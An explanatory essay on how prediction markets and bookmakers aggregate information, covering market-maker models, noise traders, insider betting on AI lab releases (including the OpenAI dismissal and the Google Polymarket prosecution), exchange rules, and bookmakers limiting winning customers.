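Three traders entered the market above and left a quarter of the variance in place. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz explained why some must always remain. If a price reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody could profit from doing the research, so nobody would pay for it. But if nobody did the research, the price would reflect none of it, and the first person to do it would profit. The market settles in between, at what Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are wrong by just enough for traders to recover the cost of their research.

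A forecast can therefore get worse when research becomes more expensive. If a laboratory stops publishing technical details and the cost of finding out what it is doing rises from $60 to $100, the third trader drops out and a third of the variance remains. At $130 the second trader also drops out, and half of the variance remains.

Noise traders' losses pay for all of this. Without noise traders, trade can stop entirely, as Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in their 1982 no-trade theorem. Suppose that everyone is rational, started from the same beliefs, and has no reason to trade except private information. Someone offers to sell Yes at 60 cents. A potential buyer reasons that the seller must have evidence against Yes, and lowers their estimate. If the buyer still wants the contract, the seller reasons that the buyer must have evidence for Yes, and withdraws the offer. Each side's willingness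 to trade is a reason for the other to refuse, so they never trade and their private information never reaches the price. For this reason, Glosten and Milgrom give their traders differing needs for cash and savings. Without those differences, the market maker would set a spread wide enough to prevent all trade.

Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, describe noise traders as agents that theorists have hypothesized. In stock markets, the usual examples are people who sell shares to pay for a house or to rebalance their savings. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that nobody uses a prediction market for either purpose. The noise traders in one are people who have an opinion about the event and wrongly believe it gives them an advantage.

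### Losing market makers or noise traders

When market makers leave, those who remain can charge more than they need to break even. Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1 and informed traders place 10% of orders. Market makers break even by buying at 45 cents and selling at 55. If those who remain add 5 cents on each side, they sell at 60. An analyst who puts the chance at 58% would have bought at 55 cents but won't buy at 60, while an insider who knows that the event will happen still buys. The price therefore loses the knowledge of partly informed traders before that of traders who are certain. For AI forecasts, that means outsiders who study release patterns stop trading while the laboratory's own staff continue.

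Glosten and Milgrom's work suggests how to tell why a spread has widened. When a market maker widens the spread to guard against informed traders, each trade changes the market maker's estimate, so the price tends to stay where the trade left it. When the spread covers costs or extra profit, trade prices bounce between the bid and the ask, so a rise tends to be followed by a fall. A wider spread with more bouncing points to a loss of market makers. If the spread widens and price changes persist, the share of informed traders has probably gone up.

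Bringing market makers back may help traders more than it helps the forecast. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, proposes testing this separately for official market makers, for payments to people who post waiting orders, and for automated trading. Dalen has run the method only on 320 simulated markets, so the claim is still a hypothesis.

Losing noise traders may not reduce a price's accuracy at first. In Kyle's model, if noise trading halves and the number of informed traders stays the same, each informed trader halves their order and the price is exactly as accurate as before. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the price becomes accurate faster. If a market with 40 informed orders and 160 noise orders a week loses half of the noise orders, the informed share rises from 20% to 33%, and the price reaches 95% after about 13 orders instead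 of 36. But the opening spread rises from 20 to 33 cents, and accuracy falls later, when some informed traders decide that the research no longer pays. An operator who checked accuracy a week after the noise traders left could wrongly conclude that the forecast didn't depend on them.

Informed traders can also profit from the losses of people other than noise traders, such as a manipulator who trades at bad prices or an operator who runs an LMSR. Bossaerts and colleagues describe the LMSR program as a hybrid of Kyle's market maker and a noise trader, because it treats all orders alike and can lose only a limited amount. A subsidized market can therefore keep some informed traders after every casual trader has gone.

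### Whether present markets fit the models

Bossaerts and colleagues used Kyle's model to look for informed traders in their market with cash prizes. In the model, when a price moves away from what informed traders' information supports, they trade to push it back. Someone who has pushed a price up to 70% should therefore buy again if others push it down to 55%. The researchers labelled a trader as informed in a given market if their trades showed this pattern so strongly that it was unlikely to be chance.

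In the 152 markets analysed, about 7% of traders on average showed the pattern. Their trades made prices better at distinguishing events that later happened from events that didn't. The other traders' large trades made prices worse at this, as noise would. Markets with two or more traders who showed the pattern had more informative prices over the last two weeks of active trading than the rest. About a third of the markets had one or none, and Kyle's model implies that a single departure would matter most in those markets.

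Knowledge didn't carry over well from one topic to another. The trader who most often showed the informed pattern showed it in 64 markets but not in 42 others. If that trader had left the platform, some markets would have lost information and others only noise.

The method can miss traders, because a trader shows the pattern only if the price is wrong often enough for them to correct it. In a separate set of markets on whether scientific experiments would replicate, the markets with more detected traders had less accurate prices, which the researchers attribute partly to this problem. The results are good evidence that a few people in each market supply most of the information, but they don't test the fraction 1/(N + 1).

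Bartlett and O'Hara's study of Kalshi found larger, lasting price moves in single-name contracts, those about one company or person, as the 1985 models imply. But contrary to the models, market makers did not protect themselves with the spread. In Polymarket data on markets with a single deciding event, market makers held 92% of their positions until settlement. A market maker who sells Yes to an insider at 50 cents and holds until settlement loses 50 cents. If 20% of buyers are such insiders, the market maker needs to charge 10 cents above the midpoint to break even, as Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts. Kalshi's market makers charged about 3 cents, which is enough to break even only if informed buyers make up no more than about 6% of the total.

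They could afford this because other traders overpaid for Yes. In the single-name contracts, those priced in the 40s settled Yes only 37% of the time, and the average market traded 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which such events happened. Glosten and Milgrom's noise traders are as likely to sell as to buy, so their mistakes cancel out, whereas mistakes on Kalshi lean one way. Bartlett and O'Hara's condition for market makers to stay is

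s + (1 − m)g ≥ mL

where s is what they earn from the spread per contract, g is the surplus per contract from uninformed traders and L is the loss per contract to informed ones. With s at 3 cents, L at 50 cents and no surplus, they can bear an informed share of 6%. A surplus of 4 cents would raise that to 13%. If informed traders place 10% of the orders, market makers profit while the enthusiasts are there and lose money once they have gone, unless they charge 5 cents instead of 3.

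Two markets from early 2026 show both sides of this balance. In one, traders bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that members of his stepson's fraternity had learned of the family's plans and bought No contracts. The price of a Yes contract fell from a brief peak of 95 cents to around 40, and Bezos didn't attend. Market makers still earned $29,274 over the life of the market, because enthusiasts bought 518,000 Yes contracts at an average of 19 cents.

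The other market was on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. An executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes rose to about 90 cents. Traders who had read the rules knew that only the exact phrase counted. Over the next 40 minutes, traders bought 210,000 No contracts and 71,000 Yes contracts, and the price of Yes fell below 40 cents. Market makers lost $85,407 during the call.

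Risk may explain why skilled traders don't correct the overpricing. Selling Yes in every single-name market would have earned $9.9 million, more than twice what market makers earned by trading both sides. But the profits would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst losses all came in markets that settled Yes, where informed buyers knew more than the sellers. A Kalshi price on a single AI company is therefore likely to be a few points too high on average, even with skilled traders present.

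The narrow, subsidized spreads also make departures harder to detect. On Kalshi, a spread of a few cents doesn't mean that few informed traders are present, so a narrowing spread is poor evidence that they have left. Price impact, the amount by which a given order moves the price, is more informative but ambiguous. In Kyle's model, it rises slightly as the number of informed traders falls from four to one, then drops to zero when the last one leaves. It also doubles if noise trading halves. A collapse in price impact therefore suggests that no informed traders are left, while a rise could mean that some informed traders have left, that casual traders have left, or that an insider has arrived.

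## Finding out who is missing from forecasts about AI

A collapse in price impact suggests that a market has lost its informed traders, but it doesn't show who they were or why they stayed away. For questions about model releases, the most obvious candidates are staff at AI labs. Employers, exchanges and prosecutors acted against insider betting in 2026. Country blocks, low rewards and long waits for payment can also keep out skilled forecasters who have no inside information.

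### Bets that may have come from inside OpenAI

In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and The Information reported that four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The public trading records show the accounts' earnings, but not whether their owners worked at OpenAI.

Unusual Whales, a financial data company, looked for similar bets on OpenAI going back to March 2023. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on factors including account age, trading history and bet size. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report by Wired, gives two examples. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI fired Sam Altman as chief executive, a new wallet bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never bet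 again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet $309,486 on the right outcome.

The 13 wallets would be weaker evidence of inside knowledge if other new wallets had bet just as heavily on launches that didn't happen. Anyone can check this in Polymarket's public trades by adding up what new wallets staked on each side in the last 40 hours of every past release question, including those that settled No. If new wallets were right much more often than the prices they paid implied, some of their owners probably had inside knowledge.

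Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee who, according to an internal message from the executive Fidji Simo, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades.

### What employers forbid

OpenAI updated its policy shortly before the dismissal to clearly ban staff from betting with confidential information, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). On that wording, an OpenAI researcher may still bet on a Google release, or on an OpenAI release if they know only what the public knows about it. But a researcher who won a bet on an OpenAI release might struggle to prove they had used only public information, so cautious staff have a reason to avoid those markets altogether.

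The small stakes in most AI markets make that caution sensible. The four accounts that bet before GPT-5.2 made about $3,250 each on average. Suppose an employee earns $400,000 a year and thinks a bet carries a 1% risk of dismissal, which would cost a year's pay. The expected loss is $4,000, more than the average gain. The same risk would not deter someone who could make $1 million.

Google had no comment when Semafor asked in March 2026 about bets that seemed to anticipate its search rankings. After prosecutors charged one of its engineers in May, a spokesperson called using confidential information to place bets "a serious breach of our policies" (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). The spokesperson also said the engineer had used a tool available to all employees, so thousands of people might have been able to find the same information.

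Before its IPO, Anthropic was considering requiring ordinary employees, as well as executives, to sell their company stock on schedules set in advance. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026) points out that such schedules would not affect an employee who trades Kalshi contracts on the date of a model release. Any ban on that would have to come from Anthropic's other rules, so anyone running a market on Claude releases should ask the company what those rules cover.

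A company without an explicit rule may still punish employees for betting on prediction markets. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and funds and found that few had rules written for these markets. But Matthew Gehl, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, says in Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* that many existing policies could be read to cover such bets.

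Some employers go further than OpenAI. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs barred its staff from betting on event contracts about specific companies, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms* (2026). A Goldman analyst who follows AI companies can't trade in a market on Anthropic's valuation, even if their estimate relies only on skill and public documents. Bank of America also restricts trading in certain company-specific contracts, according to The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets sources say*.

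### What the exchanges forbid

On 23 March 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi both announced measures against insider trading. Polymarket (2026) set out three bans:

- A trader may not use confidential information about an outcome if that would break a duty to someone else. This excludes a laboratory employee who knows a release date.
- A trader may not use a tip from a person who owed such a duty, if the trader has reason to know that this person was not allowed to trade. This excludes a friend to whom the employee mentions the date.
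- A trader may not bet on an event that they have enough authority or influence to affect. This excludes the executive who will choose the date, even before making the choice.

None of the bans excludes someone who works out a release date from public evidence, such as a new model's name in an app's published code. The bans cover both Polymarket's small US exchange and its offshore venue, where most of its trading happens, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). On the offshore venue, Polymarket can ban a wallet address or refer its owner to the police. But the owner can open another wallet, so the rule probably deters people mainly because they fear being traced.

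Kalshi now tries to stop candidates before they trade on their own campaigns, and athletes, referees and team staff before they trade on their leagues. Its announcement of these measures does not mention employees of technology companies. Kalshi's general ban on insider trading still applies to them, but Kalshi enforces it after the trade. Robert DeNault, its head of enforcement, told ABC News in *Survival is at stake* (2026) that his team searches social media, employment records and other public information for links between suspicious bettors and the event. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. Someone who relies on its AI prices could ask how many of these investigations concerned AI companies.

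On 12 March 2026, staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, reminded them that its anti-fraud rules prohibit misusing confidential information in breach of a duty. Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) describes proposals in Congress to bar people from markets in which they have a conflict of interest. Depending on how it defined a conflict, such a law could exclude a laboratory's whole staff from contracts about their employer, including those who don't know when the next model is coming.

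### The Google prosecution

On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland. They allege that he used confidential data on Google's 2025 Year in Search rankings to bet on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he risked about $2.75 million and made a profit of about $1.2 million. The alleged breach of the Commodity Exchange Act could bring him up to 10 years in prison, and the charges of wire fraud and money laundering up to 20 years each.

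According to the complaint, Spagnuolo first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person. When the internal data later showed the singer D4vd ahead, he bet on D4vd, to whom most traders then gave a "near-zero probability", according to prosecutors quoted in OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026).

His total profit is a worse guide to how much he improved prices. If he had won every bet and held every contract until it settled, he would have paid an average of about 70 cents per contract (2.75 ÷ 3.95). Much of his money would then have gone to outcomes that other traders already thought likely. He also bet on which people would not make the rankings, and buying a No contract on an unlikely candidate is expensive and adds little information.

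Spagnuolo's lawyers filed a motion to dismiss the charges on 2 September 2026, the latest reported step in the case. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes Wired's account of their arguments. The lawyers say the bets were not swaps, a type of financial contract that the Commodity Exchange Act regulates. They also argue that the United States has no authority over a foreigner in Zurich who bet on a foreign platform, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google. An employee of an AI laboratory would find the last argument harder to make, since a rival could time its own launch around a leaked release date.

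The first argument gained some support in November, when a judge in another case in Manhattan's federal court refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against the exchange Novig. The judge ruled that Novig's sports contracts are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). That ruling doesn't decide whether a contract on search rankings is a swap or bind the judge in Spagnuolo's case. If his lawyers win, laboratory staff outside the United States may have less to fear from American prosecutors, but they could still lose their jobs.

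### Barriers for people without secrets

Many informed outsiders can't legally use the largest market. Polymarket's main venue is closed to people in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and many independent AI researchers live. India blocked Polymarket on 21 May 2026, and Spain blocked both Polymarket and Kalshi five days later on gambling-licence grounds, according to The Next Web (2026). Some people get round such blocks, so an operator should check how many traders left. Polymarket's public record includes the time of each trade but not the trader's country. If accounts that had mostly traded during the Indian day stopped trading after 21 May, the block is a likely explanation. This method works less well for Spain because much of Europe is awake at the same hours.

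Small stakes matter more to people who have to do research than to insiders, who learn the answer at work. Across 435,672 settled Polymarket markets, the median trading volume was $5,817, according to Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). An analyst whose profit came to 5% of that volume would earn about $290, which is poor pay for several days spent studying a benchmark. The mean was $108,866, but a few very large markets account for most of the total volume.

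Position limits have a similar effect. Under the $850 limit that PredictIt used in 2016, someone who correctly valued a 60-cent contract at 70 cents could buy only about 1,417 contracts and expect to make about $142. A fee of two cents per contract would cut that profit to about $113.

Contracts on distant events tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Take a trader who thinks that artificial general intelligence has a 5% chance of arriving by a certain date, and who could earn 4% a year on savings. A No contract is worth 95 cents on average at the deadline, so with T years to go the trader should pay at most 0.95 ÷ 1.04^T for it. The trader therefore has no reason to bet against Yes until its price rises above these levels:

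| Time until settlement | Yes price above which the trader would bet against it |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.9% |
| 1 year | 8.7% |
| 2 years | 12.2% |
| 5 years | 21.9% |
| 10 years | 35.8% |

The same trader would buy Yes on the five-year contract only below about 4%, so we can infer little about what this trader thinks from a price between 4% and 22%, unless the exchange pays interest on the position. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the price of a long-dated contract with the median forecast on a tournament site where people answer the same question without tying up money.

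Manifold and Metaculus avoid that problem, but they can lose informed people for other reasons. A laboratory employee who forecasts a 97% chance of a release next week may breach a duty of confidentiality even if they earn nothing from the forecast. An outsider may get tired of waiting years for a score, or of having their forecast count no more in the median than one from someone who spent a minute on the question. These departures don't lead to court cases or company announcements, so an operator has to look for them in activity records.

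Suppose 40 members with good records forecast on AI questions in the first half of a year, and 25 of them returned to AI questions in the second half. Among 200 members with equally good records on other topics, 150 returned to those topics. At that rate, 30 of the 40 AI forecasters would have returned, so five more left than expected. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large roughly one time in 20. The operator can then check whether the 15 who stopped still forecast on other topics. Those who do may have taken a job at a laboratory or lost interest in the AI questions, while those who have left the site may have had reasons unrelated to AI. The operator would learn more from a short message asking the 15 why they stopped than from either count.

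### Testing whether insiders have stopped trading

If the new rules and the prosecution have driven insiders out of AI markets, prices should now move less before a release becomes public than they did in 2025. A natural measure is Nechepurenko's information leakage score, the share of a price's total move that came before the news, but it needs a correction for release dates. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found that the publicly documented insider cases systematically involve contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline. The price of such a contract should fall day by day while nothing happens.

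Nechepurenko's correction assumes that the event is equally likely on each remaining day. Suppose a contract on a model release within 30 days opens at 40 cents. With no news, the chance should fall to 1 − 0.6^(3/30), or about 5%, after 27 days. If the price is still 40 cents at that point and the laboratory then releases the model, the uncorrected score is zero, because the price didn't change between the opening and the release. Measured from the 5% baseline, the price had already covered 35 of the 95 points to its final value before the announcement, so about 37% of the information arrived early.

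An operator can calculate this for every release contract that settled Yes and compare the average for contracts that closed before 23 March 2026 with the average for those that closed later. A lower average in the later group would be consistent with insiders leaving, but it could also mean that laboratories had become better at preventing leaks to journalists. Counting the new wallets that made correct bets in the final hours would help to tell these explanations apart, though insiders who fear detection may now use older accounts. The comparison should include small markets because insiders did not concentrate in the largest markets in Nechepurenko's inventory. Its eight cases range from $148,000 to $2.57 billion in trades.

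### Whether insiders should be allowed

Robin Hanson, the economist who invented the LMSR, has argued that insiders should be allowed to trade because they make prices more accurate. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, argued similarly in 2025 that the exchange creates a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Kalshi disagrees, arguing that prediction markets only work when users trust them. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which quotes Coplan, suggests that exchanges turned against insiders partly to attract corporate partners. Polymarket's rules now prohibit much of the trading that Coplan seemed to welcome.

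The evidence that insiders improve some prices is strong. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked at large Polymarket bets on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of these bets won, but 52% won in markets on military and defence. The Collective thinks insider trading is most likely where a small group decides on behalf of an institution, because many people help to prepare the decision and know about it early. An AI laboratory's decision to release a model fits that description, although the 52% is for military and defence markets, not product launches. A high success rate can also mean that the public was wrong, as when traders underestimated Donald Trump's chances in the 2024 election.

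Mitts and Ofir, whose study Nechepurenko summarizes, flagged suspicious trades in more than 210,000 pairs of wallets and markets. The flagged trades won 69.9% of the time, and they estimated the total unusual profit at $143 million over two years. But they used profitability as one of five features to flag trades, so winning trades were more likely to be flagged and the win rate probably exaggerates what the traders knew.

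Insiders matter much less to the average price than skilled traders do. Gomez-Cram and his co-authors rated about 28 accounts as skilled for every one they flagged as a possible insider. If every insider stopped trading, probably only a few prices, including some on model releases, would become much less accurate.

How much worse a market's forecasts get without insiders depends on when the insiders would have traded. Suppose a 30-day contract on an AI release stays at 40 cents until insiders push it to 90 cents in the last 40 hours, and it settles Yes. The insiders cut the squared error of the final price from 0.36 to 0.01. But the average squared error over the 30 days falls only from 0.36 to 0.34, because they didn't trade until after day 28. Their trades would not have helped someone who needed to plan for the release a week ahead.

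Critics also argue that insiders drive away the people who lose to them. Insiders do lead market makers to widen spreads, though enthusiasts' losses kept Kalshi's market makers in profit. Casual traders have not deserted Polymarket as a whole either. Its daily active users more than tripled in the year to spring 2026, to over 150,000, while newspapers repeatedly reported suspicious bets. That growth included automated traders, and some bots look for likely insiders to copy. This copying moves an insider's information into the price faster, but it gives slower traders even worse odds. A small AI market with a few dozen regulars could lose them all without affecting the platform's totals.

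Defenders of insider trading can reply to the complaint about broken duties by saying that confidentiality is a matter between employee and employer. OpenAI dismissed its employee without needing an exchange's permission. But employers can't easily tell who owns a wallet, and many would never find out without help from investigators or the exchange. In the Google case, the FBI traced the account's cryptocurrency payments, and Polymarket says it cooperated with the authorities.

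The danger that insiders will change the outcome is harder to dismiss. An engineer who has bet $20,000 against a release this month has a reason to report a minor fault as a serious one. An exchange could ban only people with influence over the event and let others with inside knowledge trade, but in a laboratory this would still exclude many insiders. Safety testers, engineers and lawyers can all delay a launch by a few days, which is enough to change the result of a contract on an exact date.

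Operators can reduce both insiders' temptation to bet and their advantage by asking less precise questions. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective compared 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. Yes contracts on an attack on a specific day cost 10 cents on average, while those covering more than a week cost 43 cents. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would make about $9,000 on a specific day and $1,325 on the longer period. Similarly, an insider would make less by betting on the quarter in which a laboratory will release its next model than by betting on the day, and outsiders who study past releases would have a better chance of predicting the quarter.

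## What happens to betting odds when bookmakers restrict winning customers

Sports bookmakers have restricted winning customers for years, and their odds can be checked against the results of thousands of matches. Betting is therefore the best-documented case of a forecaster shutting out the people who know most. Bookmakers have a reason to restrict winners because they set the odds and pay winnings out of their own money, whereas an exchange loses nothing when a customer wins.

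### How a bookmaker recognizes a sharp bettor

Decimal odds give the amount that a winning $1 bet returns, so a bet at 2.00 breaks even on average if it has a 50% chance of winning. Bookmakers usually set odds slightly below fair value to give themselves a margin. The closing line is the last odds offered before an event starts. It reflects more bets and news than earlier odds, so a bookmaker can use it to judge whether a bet was good without waiting for the result.

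Suppose a customer backs a tennis player at odds of 2.10, and when the match starts the odds on both players are 1.95. Once the bookmaker's margin is removed, those closing odds imply a 50% chance for each player. A $1 bet at 2.10 with a 50% chance of winning returns $1.05 on average, so the bet has a closing line value of 5%, whether or not it wins. A sharp bettor is someone who regularly makes such bets.

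A customer's skill shows up much sooner in closing line value than in profit. If a customer makes $1 bets at roughly even odds and earns 3 cents a bet in the long run, each bet wins or loses about a dollar, so it takes about 10,000 bets for an average profit of 3 cents to be three standard errors above zero. If the customer's closing line value also averages 3% and varies by about 5 percentage points from bet to bet, 25 bets are enough to reach the same threshold.

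The bookmaker can then lower the customer's stake factor, the share of the normal maximum stake that the customer may bet. Suppose the bookmaker offers 1.91 on a player whose true chance of winning is 54%. A sharp bettor who stakes the normal maximum of $1,000 gains about $31 on average. The bookmaker earns about 90 cents from a casual $20 bet at a 4.5% margin, so it needs about 35 such bets to cover the loss. With a stake factor of 1%, the sharp bettor can stake only $10 and gains about 31 cents on average. If the customer keeps betting, the bookmaker still learns which player they favour and loses very little money.

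Bookmakers can identify their customers and so keep their margins low for casual bettors, whereas the market makers in Glosten and Milgrom's model have to charge everyone a wider spread.

### How many customers bookmakers restrict

*Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025) reports data that Britain's Gambling Commission requested from some of the largest online betting companies in early 2025. In 2024, the companies restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 active accounts, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons. They cut the maximum stake on 62% of the restricted accounts and closed 52%. The two groups overlap because companies often cut a customer's stakes before closing the account.

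Of the restricted accounts, 46.78% were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. These figures imply that companies restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss. Most winning accounts were not restricted, probably because many were ahead by luck. Just over half of the restricted accounts had lost money. Some of their owners may have been skilled but unlucky, and others may have bet on opposite outcomes at two bookmakers to lock in a profit, which can leave one account in loss.

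The 4.31% is a share of accounts, and many people have several. Someone with accounts at five bookmakers would have about a 20% chance of at least one restriction if each bookmaker decided independently. In a survey described in Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*, 31.8% of respondents reported a restriction within the past year. People who answer a racing newspaper's survey probably bet more seriously than most, so the survey better reflects how often keen bettors are restricted than how often the public is.

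On 10 December 2024, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked licensed bookmakers for the stake factor and closing line value of every customer whose limit was above or below the default. Its *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that bookmakers had limited 0.64% of accounts on that date. Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have a reduced limit, and those who didn't were more likely to have a raised one. The bookmakers supplied the data in confidence, and the published summary doesn't give the strength of the relationship.

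Britain's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that its bookmakers are stricter. It covers active accounts and includes closures, while Massachusetts asked for the number of registered customers, many of whom may have stopped betting. The severity of the cuts is easier to compare:

| Permitted stake as a share of the normal maximum | Britain | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 22.4% | 12.7% |
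| 1% to 49% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| 50% to 99% | 13.5% | 17.7% |

The British figures cover only accounts with a reduced stake, and the published percentages add up to slightly more than 100%. In both places, more than four-fifths of these customers were limited to less than half the normal maximum stake.

The Massachusetts regulator asked about the same accounts again in June 2025. Most stake factors hadn't changed, even where a customer's closing line value had changed substantially. A bookmaker may therefore keep restricting people who have lost their advantage. But customers who can bet only a few dollars have little reason to keep choosing carefully, so the restriction itself may explain some of the change in closing line value.

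### The reasons bookmakers give

When Massachusetts first invited bookmakers to discuss customer betting limits publicly, all but one withdrew within days of the meeting. Ifrah Law's *Massachusetts Gaming Commission Signals Intent to Regulate Sports Wagering Limits* reports that they feared revealing confidential practices and objected to the professional bettors invited to speak for customers. They later argued that limits protect them from bad actors and reduce their risk. According to Straight to the Point's *Take It To The Limit*, they told the regulator that they had limited the vast majority of affected customers for violations.

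Since 1 June 2026, Massachusetts has required bookmakers to explain each restriction to the customer. According to *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026), a bookmaker has 48 hours to send a specific explanation and has to send another each time it lowers the limit further. Customers limited before the rule took effect also receive an explanation. The regulator rejected "due to a business decision" as an adequate reason and plans to audit the notices. The rule doesn't stop bookmakers from limiting customers.

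Some of the notices describe skilled betting fairly directly. Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits* reports that FanDuel cited "pricing inefficiencies and/or market timing". This would apply to customers who bet when FanDuel's odds are out of line with the rest of the market or about to change. BetMGM warned that betting on "low-volume or unusual markets" could lead to limits. A bookmaker's odds are probably least accurate in those markets, because there are few bets and few rival prices to correct them.

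Other notices contain little information. An early letter from DraftKings was not very informative, according to *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They're Limited* (Edelstein, 2026). The notices therefore don't show whether most limited customers had broken rules or had simply bet well.

In Britain, bookmakers may restrict winning customers for commercial reasons, as long as they don't discriminate on protected grounds such as race. Australia requires bookmakers to accept minimum bets on racing. When a Massachusetts commissioner raised the Australian approach, the regulator's consultant, Dustin Gouker, replied that bookmakers would react and might make the product worse for casual bettors, according to minutes published by the Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2025).

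### Whether the odds become less accurate

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, collected closing odds from 32 bookmakers on 479,440 football matches. They converted the average odds on each result into a probability. After subtracting 3.4 percentage points for the bookmakers' margin, they found that this probability matched the share of home wins almost exactly. Some of the 32 restrict winning customers, so these restrictions hadn't stopped bookmakers as a group from producing well-calibrated odds.

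Individual bookmakers' odds were less reliable. The researchers bet whenever one bookmaker's odds were far above the average. For example, if the average odds on a home win were 2.00, which implies a 50% chance, they subtracted five percentage points and bet only if a bookmaker offered more than 2.22, the fair odds for a 45% chance. In a simulation of 56,435 bets at closing odds, this strategy made a 3.5% profit, while random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%.

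The researchers then staked real money and made $957.50 on 265 bets over five months. This adds little evidence by itself, because even with 407 practice bets included, random betting had a one in 11 chance of doing as well. But bookmakers soon began to limit the researchers' accounts. Sportingbet, for example, capped one $50 bet at $1.25.

The researchers had no special knowledge of football and used only published odds, so a bookmaker that limited their bets lost no information about the matches. It could have found the same errors by checking its rivals' odds. Some bookmakers probably did, since about 30% of the odds that the researchers' program displayed had already changed by the time they looked at the bookmaker's site.

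A customer who studies injuries or tactics brings new information. If a restrictive bookmaker turns that customer away, they can take the bet to Pinnacle, which has long advertised that it accepts winners, or to a betting exchange such as Betfair, where customers bet against each other. *The Better You Bet, The Sooner You're Gone* (Edelstein, 2025) names Circa and Prime as US bookmakers that publish their limits and honour them whether customers win or lose. The restrictive bookmaker can then copy the odds that these customers have improved elsewhere.

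Suppose an open bookmaker and a restrictive one both give each player in a tennis match a 50% chance of winning. The open bookmaker has a lower margin, so it offers odds of 1.95 on each player, while the restrictive one offers 1.91. Skilled bettors back one player with the open bookmaker until its odds are 1.80 on that player and 2.12 on the other. Without the margin, those odds imply a 54% chance for the player they backed. The restrictive bookmaker copies that estimate, adds its own margin and lowers its odds on that player to about 1.77. Until then, its forecast is four percentage points behind, and anyone who backs the player at 1.91 gets better odds than the closing ones and risks having their bets limited. Restricting winning customers therefore delays the bookmaker's forecast, but perhaps doesn't make it less accurate by the start of the match.

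Dmochowski (2026), in *The profit-bias identity in sports betting*, followed one large North American bookmaker's odds and betting totals hour by hour on 1,139 baseball games. When the bookmaker raised the home team's implied chance of winning by one percentage point, the share of money bet on that team fell by about 0.2 points over the next few hours. The odds didn't respond to changes in the share of money. Customers also heavily overbet favourites, yet the odds were consistent with good calibration. This bookmaker evidently got its probabilities from something other than the total money bet.

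Despite this result, the bookmaker may have responded to its most skilled customers, because a few trusted accounts could have moved the odds without changing the totals much. The estimate of average mispricing was also too imprecise to rule out errors of two or three percentage points.

Comparing bookmakers gives a more direct test. In *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026) scored five of them on a dataset of 90,014 football matches using log loss, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives a third to each of home win, draw and away win scores 1.099. The table shows scores for probabilities calculated from the odds alone and for probabilities that also include a correction fitted to past results.

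| Bookmaker | Treatment of winners | Log loss, odds alone | Log loss, fitted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinnacle | Advertises accepting them | 1.00428 | 1.00306 |
| William Hill | Limited Kaunitz and colleagues | 1.00359 | 1.00239 |
| Interwetten | Limited Kaunitz and colleagues | 1.00449 | 1.00333 |
| Bet365 | Not covered by these studies | 1.00341 | 1.00375 |
| Bwin | Not covered by these studies | 1.00349 | 1.00404 |

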